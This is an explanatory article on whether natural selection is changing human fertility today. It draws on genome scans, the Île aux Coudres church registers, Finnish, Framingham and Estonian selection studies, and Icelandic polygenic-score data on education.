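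Variants of MC1R, the gene responsible for most of the heritability of red hair, also affect the number of children, more strongly in women. Red-haired people in the sample did not have unusual numbers of children, and the effect remained when the researchers left out red-haired women, so partners' tastes in hair colour do not seem to explain it. The researchers conclude that the gene has some unknown role in reproductive biology.

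The strongest association with childlessness was in CADM2, a gene active in the brain that other researchers have linked to risky behaviour. Among the leading regions, it is the best candidate for an effect that works through behaviour. Mikhailova reports signs of balancing selection there, meaning selection that keeps more than one version of a gene in the population.

The genes FADS1 and FADS2 encode enzymes that convert the shorter fatty acids in plant foods into long-chain ones, such as omega-3 fats, that people otherwise get from fish and meat. According to *Precision Nutrition and Omega-3 Polyunsaturated Fatty Acids*, variants that make this conversion efficient spread through nearly all African populations about 85,000 years ago, perhaps because they let people live further from the sea. Ancient DNA shows strong selection at the same genes in Europe, which Mills and Tropf date back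 more than 10,000 years. Mathieson and colleagues found that an allele with this history is still under selection.

It's unclear why this should still matter to people who can buy fish. Changes in ancient DNA can reflect migration rather than selection, although an association with family size among living people makes selection more plausible. Any such selection began long before birth rates fell, so it isn't a response to small families. Re-adaptation would require variants whose advantage is new or larger than it used to be.

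### The timing of the first birth

Researchers have had more success using genetic data to predict when people first have children than how many they have. In *Identification of 371 genetic variants for age at first sex and birth*, Mills, Tropf and colleagues (2021) found 89 variants for age at first birth in a scan of 542,901 people and 282 for age at first sexual intercourse in a scan of 387,338. Their polygenic score for age at first birth explained up to 4.8 percent of the variation in new samples, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with having a first child 6.3 months later. By comparison, a score built from the 2016 scan explained about 0.2 percent of the variation in number of children.

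The timing and number of births share many genetic influences. Tropf and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of −0.62 between age at first birth and number of children, which implies that the two traits share 38 percent of their genetic variance (0.62 squared). Mills and colleagues also found that number of children had among the strongest genetic correlations with the timing of first sex and first birth. In the Danish twins, however, only about 10 percent of the genetic variance in number of children was shared with the age at which people first tried for a child. Unplanned births may explain part of the difference, since people who have them often never "tried".

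The link between age at first sex and age at first birth has also weakened. Among participants in UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers, the correlation was 0.60 for those born before 1941 and 0.31 for those born after 1960. Over roughly the same period, the heritability of women's age at first birth rose from 9 percent for those born in 1940 to 22 percent for those born in 1965, which again fits Udry's hypothesis.

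Mills and colleagues modelled the genetic influences on women's age at first birth using the ages at first menstruation and menopause, together with a general disposition toward "externalising" behaviour, such as impulsiveness and risk-taking. The model accounted for 88 percent of the genetic variance, and the externalising disposition alone for about 81 percent. Variants linked to an early first birth also tend to be linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, early smoking and less schooling.

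These percentages are probably too high. Mills and colleagues warn that leaving out childless people may inflate the estimate. Their measure of externalising behaviour includes the age at which women first used the pill, which must partly reflect when they began having sex. Their early comparisons within families also suggested that the scan overstates the effect of people's own genes. Parents who had children young pass on their genes, but they also raise their children in a home where early parenthood is normal.

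### Rare damaging variants and people who never have sex

These scans cover common variants. *Reduced reproductive success is associated with selective constraint on human genes* (Gardner and colleagues, 2022) examined rare variants that damage genes in which such damage is strongly selected against. Carriers had markedly fewer children, mainly because more of them had none, and the effect was stronger in men. According to a summary by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the study covered 340,925 people in UK Biobank, and men with the highest burden of damaging variants had 0.26 fewer children. That is more than ten times the effect of a single copy of a typical common variant.

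Infertility did not explain the difference, as the burden was unrelated to infertility in either sex. Living with a partner, ever having had sex, certain mental disorders, a university degree and an infertility diagnosis together accounted for 68 percent of the link between burden and childlessness in men, but only 16 percent in women. The first two contributed most. Gardner and colleagues suspect that the variants affect thinking and behaviour in ways that make it harder for men to find a partner.

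Few people carry a heavy burden of damaging mutations, so this burden explains less than one percent of the likelihood of childlessness. Selection against these mutations is also unlikely to raise birth rates. New ones arise in every generation as selection removes others, so the population's overall burden stays mostly the same.

*Life without sex* (Abdellaoui, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) studied 405,117 British people aged 39 to 73, about 1 percent of whom said they had never had sex. Common genetic variants accounted for 17 percent of the variation in this trait among men and 14 percent among women. Comparing siblings to allow for differences between families reduced the predictive effect of a polygenic score for the trait by only 7.4 percent, compared with 49 percent for educational attainment in an earlier study.

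The genetic correlation between never having sex and being childless was 0.68 in women and 0.65 in men. People who never have sex are bound to be childless, which alone would produce a correlation, so Abdellaoui and colleagues measured childlessness only among people who had had sex. Something in the genetic makeup of people who never find or never want a sexual partner therefore also makes childlessness more common among people who have had sex.

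Abdellaoui and colleagues lean toward difficulty finding partners as the explanation for why some people had never had sex. Men who had never had sex were slightly more common in areas with fewer women, and people who had never had sex were lonelier and less happy than others. A lack of sexual attraction is a poor explanation on its own, because more than half of the asexual people in a large British survey had had sex. But the researchers could not separate people who wanted a partner from those who did not.

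The common genetic variants linked to sexlessness also tend to be associated with more education and higher intelligence, with genetic correlations of around 0.5, whereas rare damaging variants are associated with less education and lower intelligence. Evidently, very different inherited traits can lead to childlessness.

### Wanting children or being able to have them

Like the Swedish twin study of childlessness, a scan of births cannot directly separate the wish for children from the capacity to have them. The biology of the 43 regions points toward capacity, but pooling 45 studies biases the results in that direction. Endometriosis makes conception harder across countries and decades, whereas a fondness for babies may add a child only where couples plan their families, so the variants behind that fondness would be much harder to detect in pooled data. The leading variants also explain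 so little of the variation in family size that most of the genetic influence could still work through behaviour.

The results for first births, rare variants and sexlessness suggest that some of it does. But finding a partner, leaving school early and taking risks are different from wanting children. If selection favours people who plan less carefully, birth rates could rise without anyone wanting larger families. That would count as re-adaptation, but a contraceptive that needs no planning, such as an implant, could cancel the rise within a generation. A rise caused by a stronger desire for children would be harder to cancel, because people who want children stop using contraception.

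Scans of other traits could help tell these possibilities apart. Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits*, searched for variants linked to infertility. A variant linked to fewer children but not to infertility is more likely to act through behaviour. The most direct test would be a large genome scan for the number of children people say they want before they have any. The American twin study of desired family size suggests such a scan would find linked variants.

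## Île aux Coudres, where women came to have their first child earlier

A scan that links DNA variants to people's number of children can show which variants selection favours now, but not whether selection has already changed the population. Researchers can look for such a change in family records that cover many generations, such as those from Île aux Coudres, an island of 34 square kilometres in the St. Lawrence River, about 80 kilometres northeast of Québec City. Thirty families settled there between 1720 and 1773, most women born on the island married island men, and the church registers give the dates of their births, marriages and deaths. Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection*, used the registers to argue that women there evolved to have their first child earlier. Mawass (2023), in *Étude génétique quantitative de l'évolution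 des traits d'histoire de vie*, a doctoral thesis that Milot supervised, calls this the only robust demonstration so far of a recent human population evolving in response to selection.

### Earlier births and larger families

The study covers women who married between 1800 and 1939 and had at least one child. Over those 140 years, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and the number of children per mother who lived to age 15 rose from 4.7 to 7.9. Elsewhere in Quebec, women's age at marriage apparently stayed the same in the countryside and rose in the towns.

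Some couples in the registers had unusually long gaps between births. They may have been less fertile, or may have left the island for some years and had children elsewhere. Milot and colleagues therefore ran each analysis twice, once with all 572 women and once with the 363 who had no such gaps.

The islanders did not use birth control, so a woman who started earlier usually had more children. In the larger sample, women had seven children on average between the ages of 24 and 36, or about one every two years, so starting four years earlier left time for two more. With other traits held equal, a woman who had her first child one standard deviation (4.3 years) earlier than average raised about 1.7 more children to age 15. The net advantage was closer to 1.1 children, because women who started early also tended to stop early.

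Many young people left the island after about 1790, when the farmland ran out. But mothers with more surviving children also had more daughters who married on the island, with a correlation of 0.61, so large families could still affect the island's gene pool.

### Separating genes from upbringing with a family tree

The argument depends on breeding values. A person's breeding value is their genetic value for a trait, as in the Robertson–Price identity, measured from the population average:

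age at first birth = population average + breeding value + everything else

Suppose women have their first child at 24 on average, and one woman has a breeding value of −2 years. Her genes incline her to have her first child at 22, but she may be 27 if her fiancé has to save for a house. Her daughters inherit the inclination but not the delay. Men also carry and pass on the genes involved, so a daughter's breeding value is, on average, midway between her parents'.

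Geneticists can't observe breeding values, so they predict them with a statistical method called the animal model, which uses the resemblance between all the relatives in a family tree. Sisters share half their genes on average, an aunt and niece a quarter, and first cousins an eighth. If genes cause the differences in age at first birth, resemblance should decline in the same proportions. If the childhood home causes them, sisters should be alike but cousins from different homes should not.

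Milot and colleagues included a separate term for the home that sisters shared, and adjusted for inbreeding and year of marriage. The shared home accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in age at first birth. The heritability of age at first birth was 0.55 in the larger sample and 0.30 in the smaller one, with wide intervals of 0.30 to 0.90 and 0.08 to 0.73.

They then compared the average predicted breeding values of women in eight successive 20-year birth cohorts. Between the first and last cohorts, the average fell by 2.95 years in the larger sample and by 1.74 years in the smaller one. Genetic change would explain about three quarters of the four-year fall in age at first birth by the first estimate, and a little under half by the second.

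In a small population, breeding values can also drift by chance, because each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. To test for this, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which breeding values passed down the island's family tree without selection. Each simulation used a different plausible value for the genetic variance. A trend at least as steep as the estimated one appeared in 0.9 percent of the simulations for the larger sample and 5.8 percent for the smaller one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the trend in the larger sample, but the result for the smaller sample is borderline.

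### How far to trust predicted breeding values

Predicted breeding values can include effects of the environment. If a woman has no recorded relatives, the model can only multiply her own difference from the average by the heritability. At a heritability of 0.55, a woman who had her first child two years earlier than average would get a predicted value of −1.1 years, whatever the reason. If better wages let a whole generation marry young, their predicted values would all fall, which would look like evolution. Earlier studies of wild animals also used statistical tests that found genetic trends too easily.

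The island study's evidence for genetic change is more reliable than most. Its family tree covers many generations and is densely connected, the simulations allow for uncertainty in the genetic variance, and adjusting for year of marriage should remove some of any environmental trend. But genetic and environmental changes may both have lowered the age at first birth, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

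Better food is the most obvious alternative explanation, because well-fed girls mature earlier. Milot and colleagues argue that it should also have kept more children alive, yet survival in infancy and childhood showed no upward trend. They also doubt that family customs explain the change, since these should have made sisters more alike than their shared genes predict. This second argument is weaker because brothers, uncles and cousins on the island farmed together, so more distant relatives also shared an environment, and a term in the model for the childhood home would miss much of that. In simulations on French-Canadian family trees, Mawass found that genetic estimates became much less accurate when the model left out a source of resemblance between relatives, however large the sample.

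A change in when people could afford to marry is harder to rule out. Age at first birth correlated with age at marriage at 0.90 or higher, so the fall in age at first birth mostly reflected earlier marriage. Before 1870, nearly all household heads were farmers, and many sons who inherited no land had to leave. Afterwards, more of them could stay, work as sailors, dockers or lumbermen, and raise a family in a house without farmland. Men who no longer needed a farm could perhaps marry sooner, and this need not have affected child survival. Milot and colleagues accept that the new occupations may have contributed to larger families, but found no clear evidence that they did.

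The estimated genetic change is also large for the amount of selection. The figures for the larger sample imply that weighting women by their number of surviving children lowers the average age at first birth by about 0.95 years. At a heritability of 0.55, the breeder's equation predicts a fall of about half a year per generation, or 2.4 years over 140 years. That is close to the larger sample's estimate of 2.95 years, but the prediction halves to about 1.2 years if selection acted only on mothers. Some genetic change seems likely, but it was probably less than 2.95 years.

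### Three neighbouring populations

Mawass repeated the test in three larger French-Canadian populations: Charlevoix (the region that includes the island) and nearby Côte-de-Beaupré and Bois-Francs. The women were born between the late seventeenth century and the early nineteenth, so most of them lived before the women in the island study. Selection favoured earlier first births in all three populations, but heritability averaged only about 0.11, and breeding values did not change in any of them.

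The most surprising result is for Charlevoix, where the Robertson–Price identity predicted that age at first birth would fall by 0.07 standard deviations per generation. Mawass converts this to 25.5 days, which would be right only if the standard deviation were one year. If ages at first birth varied as much in Charlevoix as on the island, the predicted fall is about 110 days per generation, or two years over the whole period. The gap between the predicted and observed change is therefore considerably larger than the thesis suggests.

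Women in Bois-Francs also came to have their first child earlier, but without any genetic trend. A fall in age at first birth like the one on Île aux Coudres can therefore happen for environmental reasons alone. A later preprint of this work, *Contrasting evolutionary outcomes in a human life history trait*, concludes that populations often do not evolve even when selection is consistent and the trait is heritable.

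### The effect on the island's population

If the genetic change on Île aux Coudres was real, it should have made the population grow faster. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017) measured how much each of 220 women born there between 1772 and 1880 contributed to that growth. For each year of a woman's life, they calculated how fast the population grew with and without her, then added up the differences. The total reflected both her own survival and her children who lived to at least age one.

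Age at first birth explained 15.9 percent of the variation in these contributions, and breeding values for age at first birth explained 6.1 percent. In a sample that included women with long gaps between births, breeding values explained 17.3 percent. Women with breeding values for an earlier first birth contributed more through their children but tended to contribute slightly less through their own survival, which suggests that early childbearing reduced their survival.

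Pelletier and colleagues also estimated how the population would have grown if breeding values had stayed at the level of the first cohort. Annual growth would have been 0.11 percentage points lower, equivalent to about one fewer child per year for every 250 women. Compounded over the 108 years in which the population tripled, this difference would have left it about 12 percent smaller.

These figures are not independent evidence of evolution, because Pelletier and colleagues took their breeding values from the 2011 study. If those values partly reflect easier marriage, the 6.1 and 12 percent figures are too high. The 15.9 percent figure is unaffected because it uses the ages in the registers.

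### Finland, where women kept starting late

Preindustrial Finland had similarly strong selection but no comparable fall in age at first birth. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* (Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues, 2013) covers 1,229 women and 1,093 men from seven farming and fishing parishes, born between 1621 and 1937. Only about 65 percent of children survived to age 15, so the researchers measured fitness by the number of grandchildren.

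Women who had their first child one standard deviation (5.3 years) earlier had 3.1 more grandchildren, and men had 2.3 more. The selection gradient was −0.39 for women and −0.27 for men. The heritability of age at first birth was 0.09 for women and 0.19 for men, and the genes for an early first birth largely overlapped with those for having many grandchildren, with a genetic correlation of −0.82 in women. The breeder's equation predicts that women's age at first birth should have fallen by a little over two months per generation, or about two years over the twelve generations in the records.

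Yet the age at first birth stayed relatively high throughout the 350 years, averaging 26.5 for women and 28.7 for men. Bolund and colleagues suggest that couples had to build up enough resources before they could marry, which usually took until their mid- to late twenties. On this account, even a woman inclined to have her first child at 21 had to wait until the couple had a farm or a steady income.

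This explanation is speculative, as Bolund and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not test whether breeding values changed over time. Finns may have evolved a stronger inclination to have children early that had little visible effect while setting up a household was expensive. In that case, the age at first birth would have fallen once marriage became easier, and part of the fall would have come from genetic change built up over centuries. Alternatively, the genes may have hardly changed, as in Charlevoix.

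### Why a response was easier to see on the island

Families on Île aux Coudres lived under unusually uniform conditions. The first settlers divided the land evenly, everyone belonged to the same church, and more than 80 percent of the husbands with a recorded occupation were farmers. When families differ little in wealth and schooling, genes account for a larger share of the remaining differences. This may be why heritability was 0.30 to 0.55 on the island, compared with an average of 0.11 in five earlier studies of other populations. In rich countries today, one woman may leave school at 16 and another finish a doctorate at 30, which affects when they have children regardless of their genes.

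Without birth control, starting early led almost automatically to a larger family. Today, a woman can have her first child at 22 or at 32 and stop at two either way. Starting early is still an advantage, because people who start late are more likely to run out of time. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* still found selection for earlier first births among women.

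Customs on the island were stable enough for selection to keep acting in the same direction, and its strength was similar for couples who married before and after 1870. Even there, the potential for genetic change varied with living conditions. Mawass, Mayer and Milot (2022), in *Genotype-by-environment interactions modulate the rate of microevolution in reproductive timing in humans*, used the infant mortality rate in the women's early years as a sign of hardship. According to Mawass's thesis, predicted genetic change per generation was larger under harsh early conditions than under mild ones. In rich countries, contraception, schooling and women's work have changed far more over the last few generations than conditions on the island did, so the same genes may not keep the same advantage for 140 years.

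Selection still has heritable variation to act on today. In *Effects of the demographic transition on the genetic variances and covariances*, Bolund, Hayward and colleagues (2015) estimated that Finns had enough of it both before and after birth and death rates fell.

Families on the island were large in 1800 and larger by the 1930s, so the response to selection there was not a re-adaptation to low birth rates. Selection favoured earlier first births among people who already had many children, and it lowered the age at first birth by at most about three years in 140. Since 1970, some populations have postponed births by three years within a few decades, which would completely hide a genetic change of that size.

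## Framingham and Estonia, where selection was strong and the predicted change did not appear

On Île aux Coudres, selection favoured earlier first births, and women came to have their first child earlier. Selection has also favoured earlier first births in several rich countries, but women there have postponed them. This mismatch is especially clear in a forecast for women in the American town of Framingham and a study of people born in Estonia between 1925 and 1977. Both use a method that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983.

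### Fitting a curve to family sizes

Lande and Arnold's method is a regression. It finds the curve that best describes how relative lifetime reproductive success varies with a trait. The trait, written z, is in standard deviations from the average, so a person of average height has z = 0:

relative reproductive success = a + βz + ½γz²

The linear term, β, is the selection gradient. If β is −0.2 for age at first birth, a woman who has her first child one standard deviation later than average has about a fifth fewer children than average. Selection that pushes a trait in one direction like this is called directional.

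The quadratic term, γ, describes how the curve bends. If γ is negative, the curve is an arch. When the top of the arch lies within the normal range of the trait, people at both extremes have fewer children, and selection is stabilizing, which means it narrows the spread of the trait whether or not the average moves. If γ is positive, the curve bends upward, and selection may favour both extremes. Because of the ½ in the formula, researchers who regress on z and z² have to double the coefficient on z² to get γ.

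Both kinds of selection can act on a trait at once. Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, applied the method to 217,728 women and 158,638 men in UK Biobank. For height, β was 0.022 in men and −0.028 in women, and γ was −0.015 and −0.019. An arch peaks where z = −β/γ, so the number of children was highest for men about 1.5 standard deviations taller than average and for women about 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average. By the formula, men at the peak had only 1.6 percent more children than men of average height, and women at the peak had only 2 percent more than women of average height.

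Researchers can also put several traits into one regression. Each gradient then describes the effect of one trait with the others held constant, which separates selection on blood pressure from selection on weight, for example. To predict the next generation, they also need the genetic covariance between the traits, because genes that increase weight may raise blood pressure as well:

change in blood pressure = (its genetic variance × its gradient) + (genetic covariance with weight × gradient for weight)

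Suppose the genetic variance of blood pressure is 0.4, its genetic covariance with weight is 0.2, and the selection gradients are −0.05 for blood pressure and 0.15 for weight. Selection on blood pressure then lowers it by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, but selection on weight raises it by 0.03, so blood pressure rises by 0.01. Stearns, Byars and colleagues (2010) explain in *Measuring selection in contemporary human populations* that a trait under selection to decrease may fall, rise or stay the same.

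A regression cannot control for traits that nobody measured. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, a critique of the method, lists unmeasured influences on fitness and very closely correlated traits among the main sources of error. Svensson (2023), in a retrospective on forty years of the method, also points out that selection can act on traits with no heritable basis, so a trait can have a selection gradient without being inherited.

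### The Framingham forecast

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, regularly measuring their weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) used it to predict how women there would evolve. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *We're not there yet*, they had data on 2,238 postmenopausal women from two generations. They combined measurements of selection on each trait with estimates of genetic variances and covariances.

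The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne lists the forecasts in *Are humans still evolving?* (2009), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. They cover ten generations, or about 300 years.

| Trait in women | Forecast change over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | −3.6% (from 224 to 216 mg per 100 ml) |
| Systolic blood pressure | −1.9% |
| Height | −1.3% (2.1 cm) |
| Weight | +1.4% (about 1 kg) |
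| Age at first birth | −1.7% (from 26.18 to 25.74 years) |
| Age at menopause | +1.6% (0.8 years) |

The forecast for age at first birth amounts to a little over five months in ten generations, or 16 days per generation.

Byars and colleagues predicted only how the women's descendants would differ from what they would have been without evolution. Ewbank, a demographer, told Time that a new school-lunch programme could wipe out the predicted changes, but that Framingham women would probably still be 2 cm shorter than they would have been without selection. A rise in the age at first birth therefore would not refute the forecast. The forecast is also very hard to test, because nobody can observe the same town without selection.

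The forecast may also be too large, because the calculation counts any family custom of early motherhood as genetic. Byars and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not separate genes from culture, according to *Why Evolution Is True*.

### Half a century of Estonian births

*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, by Richard Meitern and Peeter Hõrak, uses data from the national population register. The youngest people in the data were 45 when Meitern and Hõrak obtained it, so nearly all had finished having children. Meitern and Hõrak compared each person with others of the same sex and birth year, then fitted separate curves for each level of education.

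Selection favoured earlier first births at every level of education. The gradient was −0.30 for women with primary education, −0.20 for those with secondary or vocational education, and −0.14 for those with tertiary education. At an average of about 1.8 children, having a first child one standard deviation later went with 0.54 fewer children among the least educated mothers and 0.25 fewer among the most educated. For men, the gradient was between −0.18 and −0.21 at all levels.

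For women with more than primary education, the gradients stayed fairly stable across the 52 birth years. Women's average age at first birth, however, fell until the cohort born in 1965 and then rose. Among women with tertiary education, it rose from 24.4 years for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. This three-year rise across eleven birth years is nearly seven times the change forecast for Framingham over ten generations, and in the opposite direction.

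Before 1965 the trend had matched the direction of selection, but Meitern and Hõrak do not attribute it to selection. The Soviet state allocated most new housing, and having a baby improved a young couple's chances of getting a flat. The housing queue lasted until the late 1980s, which probably explains why Estonians began postponing births later than people in many other countries.

Selection on education ran in opposite directions in women and men. Women with primary education had 2.14 children on average, compared with 1.74 for women with tertiary education. Men with primary education had 1.64, compared with 1.98 for men with tertiary education. If the same genes influence schooling in both sexes, these two pressures should largely cancel out, because sons and daughters inherit from both parents.

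The pattern in men became clear only among those born from the 1950s onwards. Meitern and Hõrak suggest that education began to matter more for finding a partner when Estonia moved to a market economy. In 1989, university graduates earned only 8 percent more than the average wage, and workers with primary education only 3 percent less. In the 1990s, the least educated men lost a disproportionate amount of income and were more often unemployed.

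Missing records of fathers may explain some of the pattern in men. The register links every birth to the mother, but to the father only if she reports him. Meitern and Hõrak suspect that the missing fathers are mostly poorly educated men, who would then appear to have fewer children than they do. This would exaggerate selection for education in men, especially in the later cohorts, but would not affect the figures for women.

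The gradients for timing leave out people without children. Genetic variants associated with a later first birth also predict childlessness, so the Estonian figures probably underestimate selection for an earlier first birth.

Selection for a later last birth was stronger still, with gradients of 0.22 to 0.38 among women, but this is partly because each additional birth raises a woman's age at last birth. The strong stabilizing selection on the spacing of births, with γ between −0.24 and −0.50, may also partly reflect how spacing was calculated. Meitern and Hõrak divided the years between first and last birth by the number of children, which gives the parents of an only child a spacing of zero. If the regression included these parents, very short spacing would go with small families by definition.

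### Why first births came later

The simplest explanation is that changes in the environment hid a small genetic response. A gradient of −0.20 and a heritability of 0.15, which Tropf and colleagues estimated for British and Dutch women, predict a fall of 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If ages at first birth vary as much as they did on Île aux Coudres, that is about seven weeks. The Estonian cohorts span less than two generations, so selection could have lowered the age at first birth by three months at most, which is too little to detect beneath a three-year rise. At the same pace, selection would need about 23 generations, or 700 years, to undo the rise, even if nothing else changed.

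Environmental change has also affected height more than selection has. The average height of Japanese people has risen by more than 11 cm since 1900, according to *Are we still evolving?* (2010), a later post on Coyne's blog. Better food and medical care produced this rise in a few generations, while selection in other industrial populations was favouring shorter people. The rise is five times the decrease in average height forecast for Framingham, and again in the opposite direction.

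Circumstances can also keep people from having children early, as the cost of setting up a household may have done in pre-industrial Finland. Meitern and Hõrak recount that the poorest women there started latest, even though they would have gained the most descendants by starting early.

Alternatively, selection may act on the measured trait but not on the genes behind it, so that no genetic response occurs. Sanjak and colleagues checked this by estimating the genetic correlation between each trait and relative reproductive success. Taller men had slightly more children, but the genetic correlation was −0.007, effectively zero. Selection on men's height should therefore produce no genetic response, much as in the Soay sheep.

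For age at menopause, the genetic and measured associations with number of children had opposite signs. British women who reached menopause later had very slightly more children, in line with the Framingham study, but the genetic correlation between the two traits was −0.168. On that evidence, menopause should come earlier in future generations, whereas Byars and colleagues predicted that it would come later.

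The selection gradient on women's education in UK Biobank was −0.061, so more educated women had fewer children. When Sanjak and colleagues added age at first birth to the regression, the sign reversed, and among women who started at the same age, the more educated had slightly more children. Educated women seem to have smaller families mainly because they start later. Selection against a late start could still make genetic variants associated with more schooling rarer.

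Sanjak and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.593 between age at first birth and women's reproductive success, the strongest they found. Kirk, Blomberg and colleagues (2001), in *Natural selection and quantitative genetics of life-history traits in western women*, had similarly found in twins that, among the ages at first menstruation, first birth and menopause, only age at first birth had a strong genetic link to fitness.

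The Robertson–Price identity turns this correlation into a prediction. The genetic covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two genetic standard deviations. For age at first birth, a heritability of 0.15 gives a genetic standard deviation of √0.15, or 0.39. For women's relative reproductive success, Sanjak and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.056. If its total variance was about 0.5, close to the 0.56 of the ten women, its genetic standard deviation was √(0.056 × 0.5), or 0.17. The predicted change is then

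−0.593 × 0.39 × 0.17 = −0.04 standard deviations per generation

The breeder's equation gives almost the same answer. The gradient among women in UK Biobank was about −0.3, and multiplying it by 0.15 gives −0.045. Much of the association between having a first child early and having a large family therefore seems to be genetic, although genetic correlations can also reflect the homes that parents provide.

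The predicted change could also have failed to appear because selection changed direction, as it did for Estonian men's schooling. Among men born between 1925 and 1942, those with secondary education had fewer children than those with only primary education, but in later cohorts the men with secondary education had more. Over the whole period, the gradient for secondary education was only 0.054.

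Selection favoured an early first birth throughout. But the genes that inclined people to start early may have differed over time, as may have happened with family size in Denmark. For example, people who planned ahead might have had a baby early to get a Soviet flat, while similar people twenty years later might have waited for the sake of a career. Selection on genes that incline people to plan ahead would then have reversed, but the gradient for age at first birth would not have shown it.

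Of these explanations, environmental change is the best supported for age at first birth. The shifts in the environment were many times larger than any plausible response to selection. Sanjak and colleagues also do not expect selection to explain the trends in the traits they studied, since most of the selection gradients they measured were about ten times weaker than those in other species. But ages at first birth cannot show whether genetic change also occurred. Detecting it requires DNA from people born in different decades, like the Icelandic samples in which variants associated with education became rarer while schooling expanded.

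## Education-linked variants in Iceland and the United States

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, compared the DNA of Icelanders born up to 80 years apart and found that variants associated with more education had become rarer. Comparing DNA can reveal genetic change even when the environment changes much faster. Someone born in 1985 could expect far more schooling than someone born in 1915, but schooling does not alter the variants a person carries. The researchers also counted how many children carriers had, so they measured both selection and the genetic change that should follow from it.

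### Fewer children before 22

The company deCODE genetics has DNA data on more than 150,000 Icelanders, in a country of about 317,000 people, and a genealogy that is nearly complete for anyone born after 1910. Kong and colleagues used about 620,000 positions in the genome to give each person a polygenic score for education. They took the weight for each position from a genetic study of 278,948 people that excluded Icelanders, because a score looks more accurate than it is when tested on the people used to calculate its weights. The score explained 3.74 percent of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, compared with 0.10 percent for the strongest single variant.

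Among 109,120 people born from 1910 to 1975, women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children and had their first child about seven months later. For men, the differences were 0.054 children and about five months. For 35 of the 120 individual variants most strongly linked to education, the version associated with more education was also significantly associated with later first births in women, compared with about six expected by chance.

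Very early births account for the whole difference in family size. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score was no longer associated with the number of children. Women with high scores also had fewer children between 22 and 30, but they made up for that after 30.

Longer schooling explains only part of the link between higher scores and fewer children. Among women with known education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.097 fewer children, or 0.071 fewer among women with equal schooling. Among the 11,055 women who had only the compulsory ten years, the difference was 0.079. Men with more schooling had slightly more children than men with the same score but less schooling, yet higher scores were still associated with fewer children. The breeder's equation, which uses schooling itself, would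 therefore have predicted no genetic decline through Icelandic men.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, found some support for this among 5,693 participants in a Wisconsin study. Those with a higher score for preferring small immediate rewards over larger later ones tended to have lower scores for education and age at first birth, and higher scores for number of children. This correlation between scores does not show that impatience leads to larger families.

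### The predicted and observed declines

The Icelandic data on family size predict how fast the average score should fall. Women averaged 2.84 children, so 0.084 fewer is a reduction of 3 percent. Because half of each child's genes come from the mother, the Robertson–Price identity implies that selection on mothers lowers the average score by 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or 0.0054 per decade with a generation of 27.5 years. Fathers contribute another 0.0033, for a total of 0.0087 per decade.

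This calculation leaves out the timing of births. People with high scores have their children later, so their lineages go through fewer generations per century. Kong and colleagues derived a formula that includes both effects:

change in average score per year = b/(ac) − d × ln(a/2)/c²

Here a is the average number of children, b is the effect of the score on that number, c is the average age of parents at a birth, and d is the effect of the score on that age. For women, the first term is −0.00108 and the second is −0.00021. Averaging the totals for women and men gives a predicted decline of 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

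The timing term depends on whether the population is growing. It is zero at two children per person and changes sign below two, because in a shrinking population a lineage that reproduces later shrinks more slowly. Postponing births reduced a lineage's share of the population in twentieth-century Iceland. In a country with 1.5 children per woman, it would slightly increase that share if people who started late had as many children as everyone else.

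To measure the actual change, Kong and colleagues compared the average scores of 129,808 people born from 1910 to 1990. The score fell by 0.0182 standard deviations per decade, much faster than predicted. But the company collected its samples between 1998 and 2014, when many Icelanders born in the 1910s and 1920s had died. People with high scores tend to live longer, so the survivors had higher scores than their generation as a whole, which exaggerated the decline. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the score fell by 0.0122 standard deviations per decade.

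The predicted decline of 0.0104 is within one standard error (0.0024) of the observed rate, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.017. Random drift is unlikely to explain the decline. Immigration cannot account for much of it either, because everyone in the analysis had both parents and all four grandparents in the Icelandic genealogy. A score for height showed no trend over the same period, so the method does not produce a decline in every score. Bias in who volunteered could still have affected both measurements.

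This is stronger evidence of genetic change than the trend on Île aux Coudres, where researchers had to infer genetic values from the ages at which relatives had children. But the change is small. Kong and colleagues estimate it at about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.08 between 1910 and 1990.

### Seven scores in an American survey

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) measured selection but not change between generations. The data came from the Health and Retirement Study, which has surveyed a representative sample of older Americans every two years since 1992. Beauchamp analysed 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European ancestry, born from 1931 to 1953. The women were at least 45 and the men at least 50 when they reported how many children they had.

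Beauchamp tested polygenic scores for education, body mass index, height, blood glucose, cholesterol, schizophrenia and, in women, age at first menstruation. Only the education score had a clear association with family size. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 3.3 percent fewer children than the average for their birth year, and men had 3.1 percent fewer. The Icelandic figures are similar, at 3.0 percent for women and 2.0 percent for men. Women with a higher score for age at first menstruation may have had slightly more children. The standard errors were 1 to 2 percent, so the study could easily have missed weak selection on the other traits.

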